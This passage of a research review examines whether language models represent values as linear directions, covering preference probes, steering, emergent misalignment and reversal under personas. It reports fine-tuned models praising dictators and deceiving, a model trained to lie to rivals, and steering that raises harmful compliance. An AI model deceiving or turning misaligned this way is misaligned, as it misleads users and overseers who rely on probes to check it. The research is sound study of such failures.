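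The steering results are better evidence of a shared axis, and they suggest that it represents agreement. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards a wrong answer while it reasoned aloud, it often invented premises to support that answer. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that i comes before h. The axis evidently controls whether the model accepts a claim on any subject, not just morality. It resembles the shared subspace for endorsement that other researchers found underlying six moral systems.

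### What a model chooses to do

A model's verdicts on statements may differ from its choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from choices, using a method from the team's earlier research report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. The researchers show a model two tasks, ask it to choose one and complete it, and repeat this for many pairs. The tasks include real user queries, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

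They fit a utility score μ for each task from these choices. Under the fitted model, A beats B with probability Φ(μ_A − μ_B), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal scores each win half the time. A task that scores 0.5 higher wins 69% of the time, and one that scores 1 higher wins 84%. In the earlier report, utilities from repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals, so the choices are far from random.

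A linear probe then predicts each task's utility from the activation at the end of the prompt, when the model has seen that task alone. The probe uses ridge regression, which chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ(μᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²,

where xᵢ is the activation for task i. The second term penalises large weights. Gemma-3-27B's activations have 5,376 entries and the paper fits the probe on 4,000 tasks, so without a penalty the probe could match any set of utilities exactly, like the "coin direction" in the toy model. The researchers choose α on separate tasks and test the probe on others.

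| Result for Gemma-3-27B | Earlier report | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities, new tasks | 0.86 | 0.867 |
| Correlation with utilities, held-out topics | 0.82 | 0.834 |
| Effect of steering on choices | About 17 percentage points, on borderline pairs | From about 1% to about 99% |
| Default probe applied to a sadistic persona | −0.16 | 0.243 |

Gemma tends to choose mathematics and fiction and to avoid harmful requests, so a probe could predict a task's utility well just by recognising its topic. To measure this, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a separate text encoder, a model that represents what a text says but has no part in Gemma's choices. In the earlier report, this baseline reached only 0.35 on held-out topics, but the encoder was very small, so that figure underestimates how well the text alone can predict utility. The paper uses a far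 larger encoder, with 8 billion parameters, and the probe on Gemma's own activations still does better.

A probe on the activations of the base version of Gemma predicts the instruction-tuned model's utilities at 0.63 on held-out topics, although the base model has had no training as an assistant. Much of what the probe detects could therefore be information about tasks that instruction tuning later turns into preferences.

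To separate preference from description, the researchers kept the tasks the same and used prompts to change the model's preferences. For example, "You hate cheese" makes the model avoid tasks about cheese. For the tasks these prompts target, the change in the probe's score correlates at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. In a finer test, the researchers gave Gemma a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about one interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task matching that interest had the largest change in score out of 50 tasks. This is strong evidence that the score depends on what the prompt makes the model prefer, as well as on the task.

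Steering had an unusually large effect. At layer 23, the researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of the first task and subtracted it from those of the second. As they varied the strength from negative to positive, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction, a control missing from the questionnaire experiments, had no effect. The effect in the earlier report was much smaller, at 17 points. That report used a direction from layer 31, which may explain the difference, because the researchers found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26.

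Gemma can still make nearly all the same choices without this direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more of them, between 4% and 25%. They therefore claim that a preference vector exists, but not that it is unique. After removing it, they could train a new probe that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but failed on held-out ones, so the original direction is the most general one they found.

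The steering result may also be specific to Gemma. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicts utilities even better, at 0.943 on new tasks and 0.872 on held-out topics. But in a pilot with ten pairs, steering moved that model's choices by at most 6 points at ordinary strengths, compared with 94 for Gemma.

### One vector, several characters

The researchers also measured Gemma's choices under six prompted personas. One of them, Damien Kross, enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. His utilities correlated at −0.146 with those of the default assistant. When the researchers applied the probe trained on the assistant to activations from the Kross persona, the probe's scores correlated at 0.243 with Kross's utilities.

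The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for a sadist of the same name. The two experiments used different layers, token positions and sets of tasks, so even the sign of the transfer depends on these details. The paper's more favourable figure still accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. Transfer between other personas is usually better, with an average correlation of about 0.44 over all 42 ordered pairs. In the earlier report, a probe trained on a villain predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation of 0.68.

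A probe that had learned only the assistant's tastes could do better on Kross than −0.146, the upper limit that Gilg and colleagues argue for. If scores correlate at 0.867 with the assistant's utilities, and those correlate at −0.146 with Kross's, then the scores could correlate with Kross's utilities at anything from −0.62 to 0.37. A probe whose scores didn't depend on the persona at all could reach 0.243 by tracking some feature of tasks that both characters like.

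A different experiment gives better evidence that the direction follows the persona. The researchers inserted ready-made replies that fulfilled either a harmful request or a harmless one on the same topic. Harmful replies scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones under the default persona, but 1.15 higher under the Kross persona. With the text encoder, harmful replies scored lower under both personas, by 3.23 and 1.01. The reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the score at the end of the reply. In Qwen, or at the end of the user's request, the gap shrank but harmful replies still scored lower.

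In steering experiments, the vector seems to strengthen whatever the current character favours. The assistant's vector also controls the choices of the six prompted personas, moving them from about 5% to about 95% on average. In open-ended conversation, adding it raises a judge's rating of how evil the Kross persona is from 3.14 to 4.9, but leaves the assistant's rating at 1.02, the bottom of the scale. An engineer who added the vector to make a model behave better would therefore make a cruel character crueller. Even with the default assistant, strong positive steering raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

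Probes also barely transferred between the default and sadistic personas when the researchers created the sadist by fine-tuning Qwen instead of prompting Gemma. The default persona's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the default persona's utilities, although each probe worked well on its own persona. Either the change of model or the change of method could explain the result. Probes did transfer to fine-tuned personas in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which is evidence that fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

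### The value axis

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the "value" of a situation is the total reward the system can expect from then on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks value in this sense, meaning how likely the model's current approach is to achieve its goal.

The researchers used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the player has worked out the rule, its next paragraph contains a point at which success becomes clear, like the dash in "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The axis is the average activation after that point minus the average before it. It separated the text on either side of that point with an AUC above 0.95 on rules that the researchers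 had not used to build it.

The axis generalises well beyond this game. On competition mathematics problems, projections onto it are higher when the model judges its answer correct, and they fall when the model writes "Wait" and changes course. Steering upwards makes the model backtrack less and explain its code less, while steering downwards does the opposite. The effects reversed when Jiang and colleagues asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis does not simply represent "yes".

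Expected success depends on the goal, whether or not the goal is worth pursuing, so it is not a value in the moral sense. A burglar who hears the lock click and a surgeon who finds the source of a bleed are both more likely to succeed. Among real chat prompts, those with the highest projections ask the model to extract data in a fixed format, and those with the lowest include questions about whether Taiwan is part of China. The extraction requests are much easier to get right, but neither kind of prompt is morally better.

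The axis is also distinct from preference. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick one favourite word from a list. After training, the copies picked it 88% of the time, but it had the highest projection onto the axis in only 36% of trials, up from 21% before training. Adding the axis to the favourite's tokens in the user's list did not make the model choose it more often.

A second direction, the "boundary axis", did affect that choice. It contrasts the paragraph after the player's first success with the one before, and steering along it raised the selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it represents how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn the user's approval. If they are right, a model with only 8 billion parameters represents the prospect of success separately from the appeal of an option, and researchers who refer to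 "the" evaluative direction need to specify which of the two they mean.

### Emergent misalignment

One argument for a goodness axis comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads a model to general misconduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Its answers were misaligned in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material for a security course.

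Soligo and colleagues then measured the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers in several such models. Models trained on different bad datasets had similar directions, mostly with cosines above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that attention heads at the same three locations contribute to misalignment in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, and that their activations can partly substitute for one another.

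From findings like these, one can argue for a general goodness axis as follows:

1. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.
2. Different kinds of bad training shift models along the same direction.
3. That direction causes most of the general misconduct.
4. The direction was present before the bad training.
5. The direction therefore represents how good or bad something is.

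*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on subjects outside the training data. A model's rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions correlates at 0.84 with its average change across the eight behaviours, so the rate is a good guide to how far a model has shifted overall. But it leaves 40.5% of the variance in the individual behaviours unexplained. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate, 68% differ by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose by 0.425 on average, while no other behaviour rose by more than 0.066. A single scale from good to bad would produce that pattern only if deception were far more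 sensitive to it than the other behaviours. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

How badly a fine-tuned model behaves also depends on the subject of the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each test prompt lies from the average training prompt in the original model's activation space. The closer the prompt lies, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tends to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If fine-tuning only shifted the model uniformly along a goodness axis, we would not expect this pattern.

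**Whether the direction is shared.** Li and colleagues repeated the comparison of directions with a wider range of training sets.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
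| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The directions are similar when the training examples have a similar format. Rewriting the same medical advice as code lowers the cosine similarity to 0.46, so part of the apparent shared badness comes from the conversational format. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studies a different route to misalignment and also finds that directions differ by domain, with similarities below the earlier 0.8. It concludes that its datasets share no single "evilness" vector.

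Nadaf has the strongest evidence that something shared causes the misconduct, although it is a four-dimensional subspace and not a single direction. He removed it from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct throughout fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. A model that never learns that behaviour cannot generalise from it, so the drop to zero does not isolate what causes the generalisation.

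Li and colleagues' experiment is evidence against a single cause of misalignment. Their Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. If both directions measured the same goodness axis, removing either should have lowered the rate.

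**Whether the direction existed before bad training.** Nadaf built his subspace before any bad training by having the model read identical replies under prompts that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. He did this in four domains, including code and sports. The resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random ones, so something shared clearly existed beforehand. But subspaces built the same way for writing style overlap even more, at 0.801. High overlap shows that a contrast stays similar across domains, and this holds for formality as well as recklessness. The model had also already been through its developer's instruction tuning, which may have created the subspace.

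The direction may not represent goodness. The original contrast was between a reckless speaker and a cautious one, and although caution is sometimes a virtue, a cautious person can still be selfish. The high cosine similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and unpopular tastes also suggests that the direction isn't about morality. One of the taste examples expresses a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which is harmless. A direction common to both is more likely to represent answers that most people would reject than to represent moral badness.

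The model could also have learned what kind of person writes such answers. In stories and in life, people who give malicious advice often also lie and admire tyrants, so a model that predicts text well needs to represent this type of character. Training it on insecure code could strengthen the character without involving any judgment of good and bad. Li and colleagues reject this explanation because prompting a model to be evil does not, on average, reproduce the link between distance and evilness. But the results differ greatly between models. In Olmo, the correlation is almost the same with an evil prompt (−0.663) as after fine-tuning (−0.645), while in Gemma-3-27B it is +0.693 with the prompt and −0.836 after fine-tuning. The persona explanation therefore remains plausible for some models.

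Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the bad end of the supposed axis. Removing a misalignment direction makes a corrupted model behave more like the ordinary assistant it was before. To show that the same axis extends to goodness, researchers would have to steer an ordinary assistant in the opposite direction and find that it became more honest, fairer and kinder, not just more cautious. Even then, they would have located the model's representation of good without describing what it includes.

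## Whether a direction keeps its meaning across contexts

A direction for a value should measure the same thing in a hospital scene, a political argument and a long role-play. One objection is that morality depends too much on context for this to work. The objection combines two claims, and only one of them is a problem for reading values along a fixed direction.

Some argue that the same act deserves different verdicts in different situations. For example, cutting open someone's chest is admirable in an operating theatre but monstrous in an alley. A fixed direction can handle this because an activation reflects all the text so far. If the activation encodes that the person holding the knife is a surgeon, the same direction can score the two acts very differently, just as it could separate punishing the guilty from punishing the innocent.

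The other claim is that the direction's meaning can change. If high projections onto it correspond to good acts at the start of a conversation and bad acts at the end, they will mislead anyone who relies on them, even if the direction worked well when the researcher fitted it.

### How context changes moral verdicts

People's verdicts on the same kind of act vary widely. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) covers six kinds of act, including stealing, lying to support someone and killing to protect someone, with 50 scenarios for each. The 101 participants, mostly French and Spanish, each judged 50 of the 300 scenarios, responding to the act with blame, support or neutrality. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Of those who judged it, 59% supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him, which matches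 10, 4 and 3 people out of 17.

A program then grouped the scenarios about each act by how people had judged them. A scenario joined a group if its distribution of judgments had a KL divergence below 0.12 from the group's average, and otherwise started a new group. The farmer's scenario has a divergence of about 0.06 from its group's average of 59% support, 33% neutral and 8% blame. Killing to protect someone ended up with five groups, so knowing only the name of the act leaves much uncertainty about how people will judge a scenario.

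When Morlat and colleagues asked three language models directly, the models matched the majority judgment only about 30% of the time, no better than picking one of the three responses at random. A predictor that combined the groups with features of each situation, such as whether a patient had consented to euthanasia, reached about 60%. But the predictor had learned from the survey and the models had only a prompt, so the gap is weak evidence of what the models represent.

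In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) measured how much specific changes of context affect the moral judgments of 22 language models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, and added context in favour of breaking it. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One version adds that his death could prevent further crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and another replaces the hostages with "your family". The models answered each version 60 times, with three wordings of the question and both orders of the options.

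Nearly every model became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules more strictly without the added context shifted about as much as the others. The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, and each person saw only one version of each dilemma.

| Added context | Open models | Closed models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule | +11.1 points | +9.1 points | +8.3 points |
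| Vivid suffering | +5.8 points | +7.7 points | +10.5 points |
| Close relationship to the person helped | +4.8 points | +6.3 points | +12.2 points |

The model averages come from the 108 dilemmas that have all three versions, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that most models respond most to explicit benefits, while people respond most to relationships. The finding about people is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 4 to 13 points for benefits and from 5 to 19 for relationships.

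Models and humans can also have similar average shifts but disagree about which dilemmas the context should affect. For the best-matching model from each of six providers, the 18 rank correlations between model and human shifts range from −0.12 to 0.61. Only three exceed 0.45, roughly the threshold for statistical significance with 20 dilemmas.

The study has no control in which the added text is morally irrelevant, so part of the effect could come from saying more about one option. That is unlikely to explain the effect of relationships, because those versions are barely longer than the originals. Whether the models should shift is a separate question. Some people would see breaking a law for a brother but not for a stranger as loyalty, and others as bias.

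Sauter and Schirmer also looked for the effect of context in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the difference in mean activations between the altered dilemmas and the originals, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the model had moved further towards breaking the rule. Adding this vector strengthened the effect of context and subtracting it weakened the effect, though steering this way lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. Subtracting a large multiple of the vector made the model less likely to break the rule than it had been without any added context. A vector for rule-breaking in general would do the same, and the weighting makes it likely that the researchers found one.

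### An ethics direction on opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) present evidence that a direction can reverse. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and recorded the activation at the token "Yes" or "No". This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. To find a direction for ethics, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer is the ethical one, keeping a tenth of the questions for testing.

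Lampinen and colleagues summarise the probe's scores, φ, in a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where aᵢ⁺ is the right answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ the wrong one. Suppose the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −3. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, it still adds 5, because only the difference counts. If the right answer falls to −1 and the wrong one rises to 1, the question adds −2. A negative margin therefore means that the direction ranks wrong answers above right ones overall, and a general shift in the activations cannot cause this.

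The researchers then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should reverse its answers. Two examples followed, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The ethics margin went from positive to negative over these three exchanges. A factuality direction that they had fitted the same way also reversed. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise, since that model gets only 73% to 78% of the ethics questions right even without the prompt.

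A request to answer in reverse does not change what is ethical, so a direction that measured ethics should have kept measuring it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that their direction may instead track which answer counts as correct behaviour. Instruction tuning rewards ethical and factual answers, so in ordinary conversations the correct answer is also the ethical one. On opposite day the two differ, and the direction tracks the correct answer.

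*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why the original data could not have settled this. In the experiment, a model should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one, because the two labels agree in every example. In conversations with rivals the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the two must sum to 1. Its AUC for the truth in those conversations was 0.006 in a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the truth could still be read from the model despite the first probe's low score. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

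The ethics result is ambiguous in the same way, since a negative margin for ethical answers on opposite day is an equally large positive margin for expected ones. For factuality, Lampinen and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding opposite-day examples to the training data, which forced the probe to find a direction that works with and without the reversed instructions. They report no such correction for ethics, so the evidence that an ethics direction can reverse comes only from the opposite-day test, and that direction may never have measured ethics.

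### Reversals in role-play

The corrected factuality direction also reversed in conversations where the model plays a role. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma two scripted conversations as if it had written the model's side. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After each script, the margin stayed about the same for general science questions but became negative for questions on the script's topic. The model's answers changed in a similar way.

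| Questions | Correct with no context | After opposite-day prompt | After consciousness script | After chakra script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Further tests suggest that the role the model plays affects the margin more than the subject does. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. When the model supplied a science fiction story at the user's request, the margin moved much less, even if the story was about a language model becoming conscious. A final exchange in which the model criticised its own statements about chakras partly restored the margin. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion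 one, so the problem may get worse as models improve at adapting to context.

In another experiment, the researchers steered the model just before it answered, along a direction that predicts whether the answer will be "Yes". With no prior conversation, this made "Yes" more likely. After the chakra script, the same steering made "No" more likely on questions about chakras, while after the consciousness script it still made "Yes" more likely. This is the most direct sign that a direction's role in the computation can change, because a change in what the model is evaluating would not explain why the same steering has opposite effects. However, the reversal occurred in only one of the two conversations, and a direction for answering "Yes" is very different from a direction for a value.

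Fitting the direction on opposite-day examples rules out only one alternative meaning. The direction could still represent what the current character would sincerely assert. That matches the facts in an ordinary conversation, and also on opposite day if the model treats the reversed answers as a game. It doesn't match them in the chakra script, where the character sincerely asserts falsehoods. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation.

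### Political personas

Political personas test moral directions more directly. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, from pairs of opposite words, and recomputed each axis under each persona. They projected 9,493 common words onto the axes. With no persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). Words nearer the liberal end tended to be nearer the good end under the liberal persona (0.75), as did words nearer the conservative end under the conservative persona (0.79).

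The researchers also trained morality probes while the model played no persona, using 4,000 pairs of uncontroversial actions, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is sick versus lying about being sick. They applied these probes to 300 actions on 30 disputed topics, including abortion and gun ownership. The probes' ratings slanted towards whichever side the model was playing. A monitor that relied on such a probe would apply a different moral standard to each persona.

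This could mean that the good–bad direction changed its meaning, or that it kept its meaning and the persona approves of different things. Two details favour the second explanation. Kind–cruel stays close to good–bad under both personas, as it should if "good" still means roughly the same thing. Liberal–conservative changes by far the most in its relations to the other axes, while good–bad is not among the top four. The political axis therefore seems to move relative to a fairly stable good–bad axis. The probes were trained on actions on which nearly everyone agrees, so their training could not separate what is right from what the speaker approves of.

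*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) separates the two explanations more carefully for truth, using 30 personas that researchers created by fine-tuning. For each persona, they fitted one truth probe on the original model and another on the fine-tuned one, then scored 14,400 statements with both probes in both models. If fine-tuning moved the statements but did not change the direction, both probes should show the same change. They nearly did. The interaction between model and probe was about a fifth the size of either main effect, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the statements along a direction that stayed in place. It is unknown whether prompted role-play also moves statements along a fixed moral direction.

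### Value trade-offs over ten turns

A conversation can also change which values a model expresses without assigning it a character. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied two conflicts from Schwartz's circle, universalism against power and self-direction against security. A language model playing the user pressed for one value for ten turns, while the researchers steered the assistant towards the same value or the opposite one through either its prompt or its activations. After each reply, a linear probe scored all ten of Schwartz's basic values. The researchers measured alignment by standardising the scores for the two conflicting values and subtracting one from the other.

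Without steering, all three assistant models leaned towards universalism and self-direction. When the user and the assistant pushed towards opposite values, the average score stayed on the side of the model's original leaning in 39 of 48 cases, regardless of which one was pushing that way. The count would have been 24 if the assistant's steering had always decided the outcome. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias usually determines the result. However, the count depends on where zero lies, which is the point at which both values score equally relative to the texts used to train the probe. A push against the original leaning that reduced the score from 1 to 0.2 would have had a large effect, but the case would still be counted among the 39.

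Steering can also wear off quickly, which the averages don't show. When the prompt favoured self-direction but the user wanted security, Qwen3-14B scored 2.10 in its first reply and only 0.1 to 0.4 in later replies. Llama-3.1-70B declined more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama-3.1-8B held steady. But when both the prompt and the user favoured power, Llama-3.1-8B's replies favoured universalism again by the seventh turn. Steering through the activations faded less, but in some directions it made the model repeat itself endlessly.

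The probe was trained on separate labelled texts, where its AUC was 0.82 to 0.84. Nobody checked its scores in the conversations against human judgment. When the score falls from 2.10 to 0.4, the assistant may have softened its position, or the probe may give the same position a lower score after a longer conversation. Asking people to rate the replies from the first and last turns would show which.

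### From one language to another

Changing the language of a text changes almost every word but can leave the moral issue the same, so comparing languages is a good test of whether a direction keeps its meaning. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained separate English and Chinese probes in Llama-3.1 for the virtue and the vice of each of the five original moral foundations. They then tested each probe on the other language. They report the English probe's accuracy on Chinese minus the Chinese probe's accuracy on English.

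| Concept | Difference | Which probe transfers better |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctity, virtue | +0.30 | English |
| Authority, virtue | +0.22 | English |
| Care | −0.28 | Chinese |
| Loyalty, vice | −0.29 | Chinese |

Probes for violations of sanctity transferred well both ways between Chinese and English, but those for unfairness, loyalty and defiance of authority transferred poorly both ways. Hu and colleagues say the two languages have a shared yet different moral subspace, and attribute the asymmetries to culture. For example, they suggest that a Chinese probe recognises care in English texts more easily than an English probe does in Chinese texts because Chinese texts about care draw on the Confucian idea of *ren*, which is broader than avoiding harm.

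One simpler explanation is that each language's sentences come from a different dictionary of moral words, and the dictionaries draw the categories differently. In the Chinese examples, refusing bribes counts as loyalty and holding a protest counts as defiance of authority. An English loyalty probe can give a low score to a story about an honest official and still recognise loyalty as English speakers use the word. The Chinese set is also more than twice as large, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote both sets without large-scale human checks.

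Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a direction transfers. Suppose an English probe labels a sentence as care if it scores above 0, and in English, care sentences score 2 and others score −2. If switching to Chinese adds 3 to every score, the two kinds of sentence score 5 and 1. The probe then labels them all as care and gets only half of a balanced set right, even though the direction still separates them perfectly and only the threshold is wrong. A measure that compares scores within one language, such as the AUC or the margin that Lampinen and colleagues use, would show this. Translating the same sentences into both languages would remove the difference in categories.

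*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 13 models across six languages, rather than their activations. The models' agreement with each language's speakers on the same dilemmas, measured by F1 (where 1 is perfect), was 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. Qwen3.5-27B's explanations used utilitarian arguments most often in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty were most common.

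The weight of particular values also depended on the language. On translated datasets, words related to loyalty made a verdict of "permissible" less likely in English, Russian and Chinese but more likely in Hindi. Words related to care made it more likely in four of the six languages, but had no significant effect in any language on the dilemmas with native judgments. Some of this variation may reflect weaker comprehension, especially in Hindi. Counts of moral words are also a crude measure of what a dilemma is about. Still, a value direction that worked perfectly in all six languages would not make a model weigh the value the same way in each.

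### Telling tracking from drift

Defenders of evaluative directions can reply that scores along such a direction should change when the context changes what the model values. Gilg and colleagues counted it as a success that harmful replies scored higher along their preference direction under a cruel persona, because that persona prefers such replies.

The reply works for preferences, but whether it works more generally depends on what the direction is supposed to measure. A direction for what the current character wants should reverse when a cruel character takes over, but a direction for cruelty should not, because the character's acts are as cruel as before. An ethics direction should not reverse on opposite day either. Researchers who decide what a direction measures only after seeing how it moves can describe any movement as tracking, so they need to make their prediction before the test.

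An experiment could combine two kinds of context. Some would change only what is right, such as Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, for which people's verdicts are available. Others would change only how to answer, such as opposite day or a code in which a random letter stands for "Yes". The researcher would fit one direction on ordinary conversations and test it unchanged in the new contexts, fit a separate direction for each new kind of context, and fit another on a mixture of contexts to test on kinds left out of the mixture. A direction would succeed if it predicted people's verdicts about each situation.

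| What is happening | Fixed original direction | Direction refitted in the new context | Direction from mixed contexts, in a new kind of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction tracks the value | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| It tracked the expected answer all along | Fails when the two differ | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The value's direction drifts | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| The model no longer represents the value in a linear form | Fails | Fails | Fails |

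Refitting a direction requires examples in which the right answer differs from the expected one. Otherwise, it will remain unclear which of the two the direction tracks. In one of Jayabahu's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a probe refitted under a new prompt on conversations with allies had an AUC of only 0.080 when used to detect the truth in conversations with rivals. A fixed probe from another prompt reached 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Both probes had been perfectly accurate with allies. The refitted probe alone would have wrongly suggested that the representation had reversed.

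Lampinen and colleagues ran a small version of the mixed-context test with their corrected factuality direction. They derived it from two kinds of context, and it failed in a third, role-play, as expected if directions drift. But two kinds of context are few, and a mixture that included several role-plays might yield a direction that still works in new ones. Nobody has yet run even this small version for ethics or any of Schwartz's values.

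## Whether separate values add up to a judgment

Even if a model had a direction for each value, and each direction kept its meaning in every context, something would still have to combine the scores into an overall judgment. The simplest way is additive evaluation, V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where each v is the score for one value and each w is its fixed weight. An engineer can specify a system's aims with a dozen weights only if this formula is at least roughly right.

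### When a sum is enough

Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision theory, deals with options that are better in one respect and worse in another. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives the condition, called additive independence, under which a person's utility for an option is the sum of separate utilities for its attributes. The condition holds if her preferences between gambles depend only on how likely each level of each attribute is, and not on which levels occur together.

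Judgments about harm and consent do not meet this condition. Let h be 1 if an act harms someone and 0 if not, and let c be 1 if the person affected consents and 0 if not. Suppose an act scores −1 (unacceptable) if it harms someone without their consent, and 0 (acceptable) otherwise. A mugger's stabbing then scores −1, and a surgeon's incision made with the patient's consent scores 0.

| Case | h | c | Judgment | Closest weighted sum |
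|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither harm nor consent | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Consent without harm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Harm with consent | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Harm without consent | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |

No rule of the form a × h + b × c + d fits all four cases. The first case requires d = 0, the second then requires b = 0, and the third then requires a = 0, so the rule also gives 0 to harm without consent.

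Two gambles show how additive independence fails here. The first gives an even chance of harm with consent or of neither harm nor consent. The second gives an even chance of harm without consent or of consent without harm. Harm and consent each have a probability of one half in both gambles, so additive independence would make the gambles equally good. But the first is worth 0 and the second −0.5, because it matters whether the harm comes with consent.

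The last column of the table gives the least-squares weighted sum, −0.25 − 0.5h + 0.5c. It is off by 0.25 in every case, yet its correlation with the judgment is 0.82. A high correlation between a weighted sum and people's verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the verdicts are additive. The errors matter more once a system acts on the formula. Consent without harm gets the highest score of the four cases, so a system that maximised this sum would collect people's consent to things that do not affect them.

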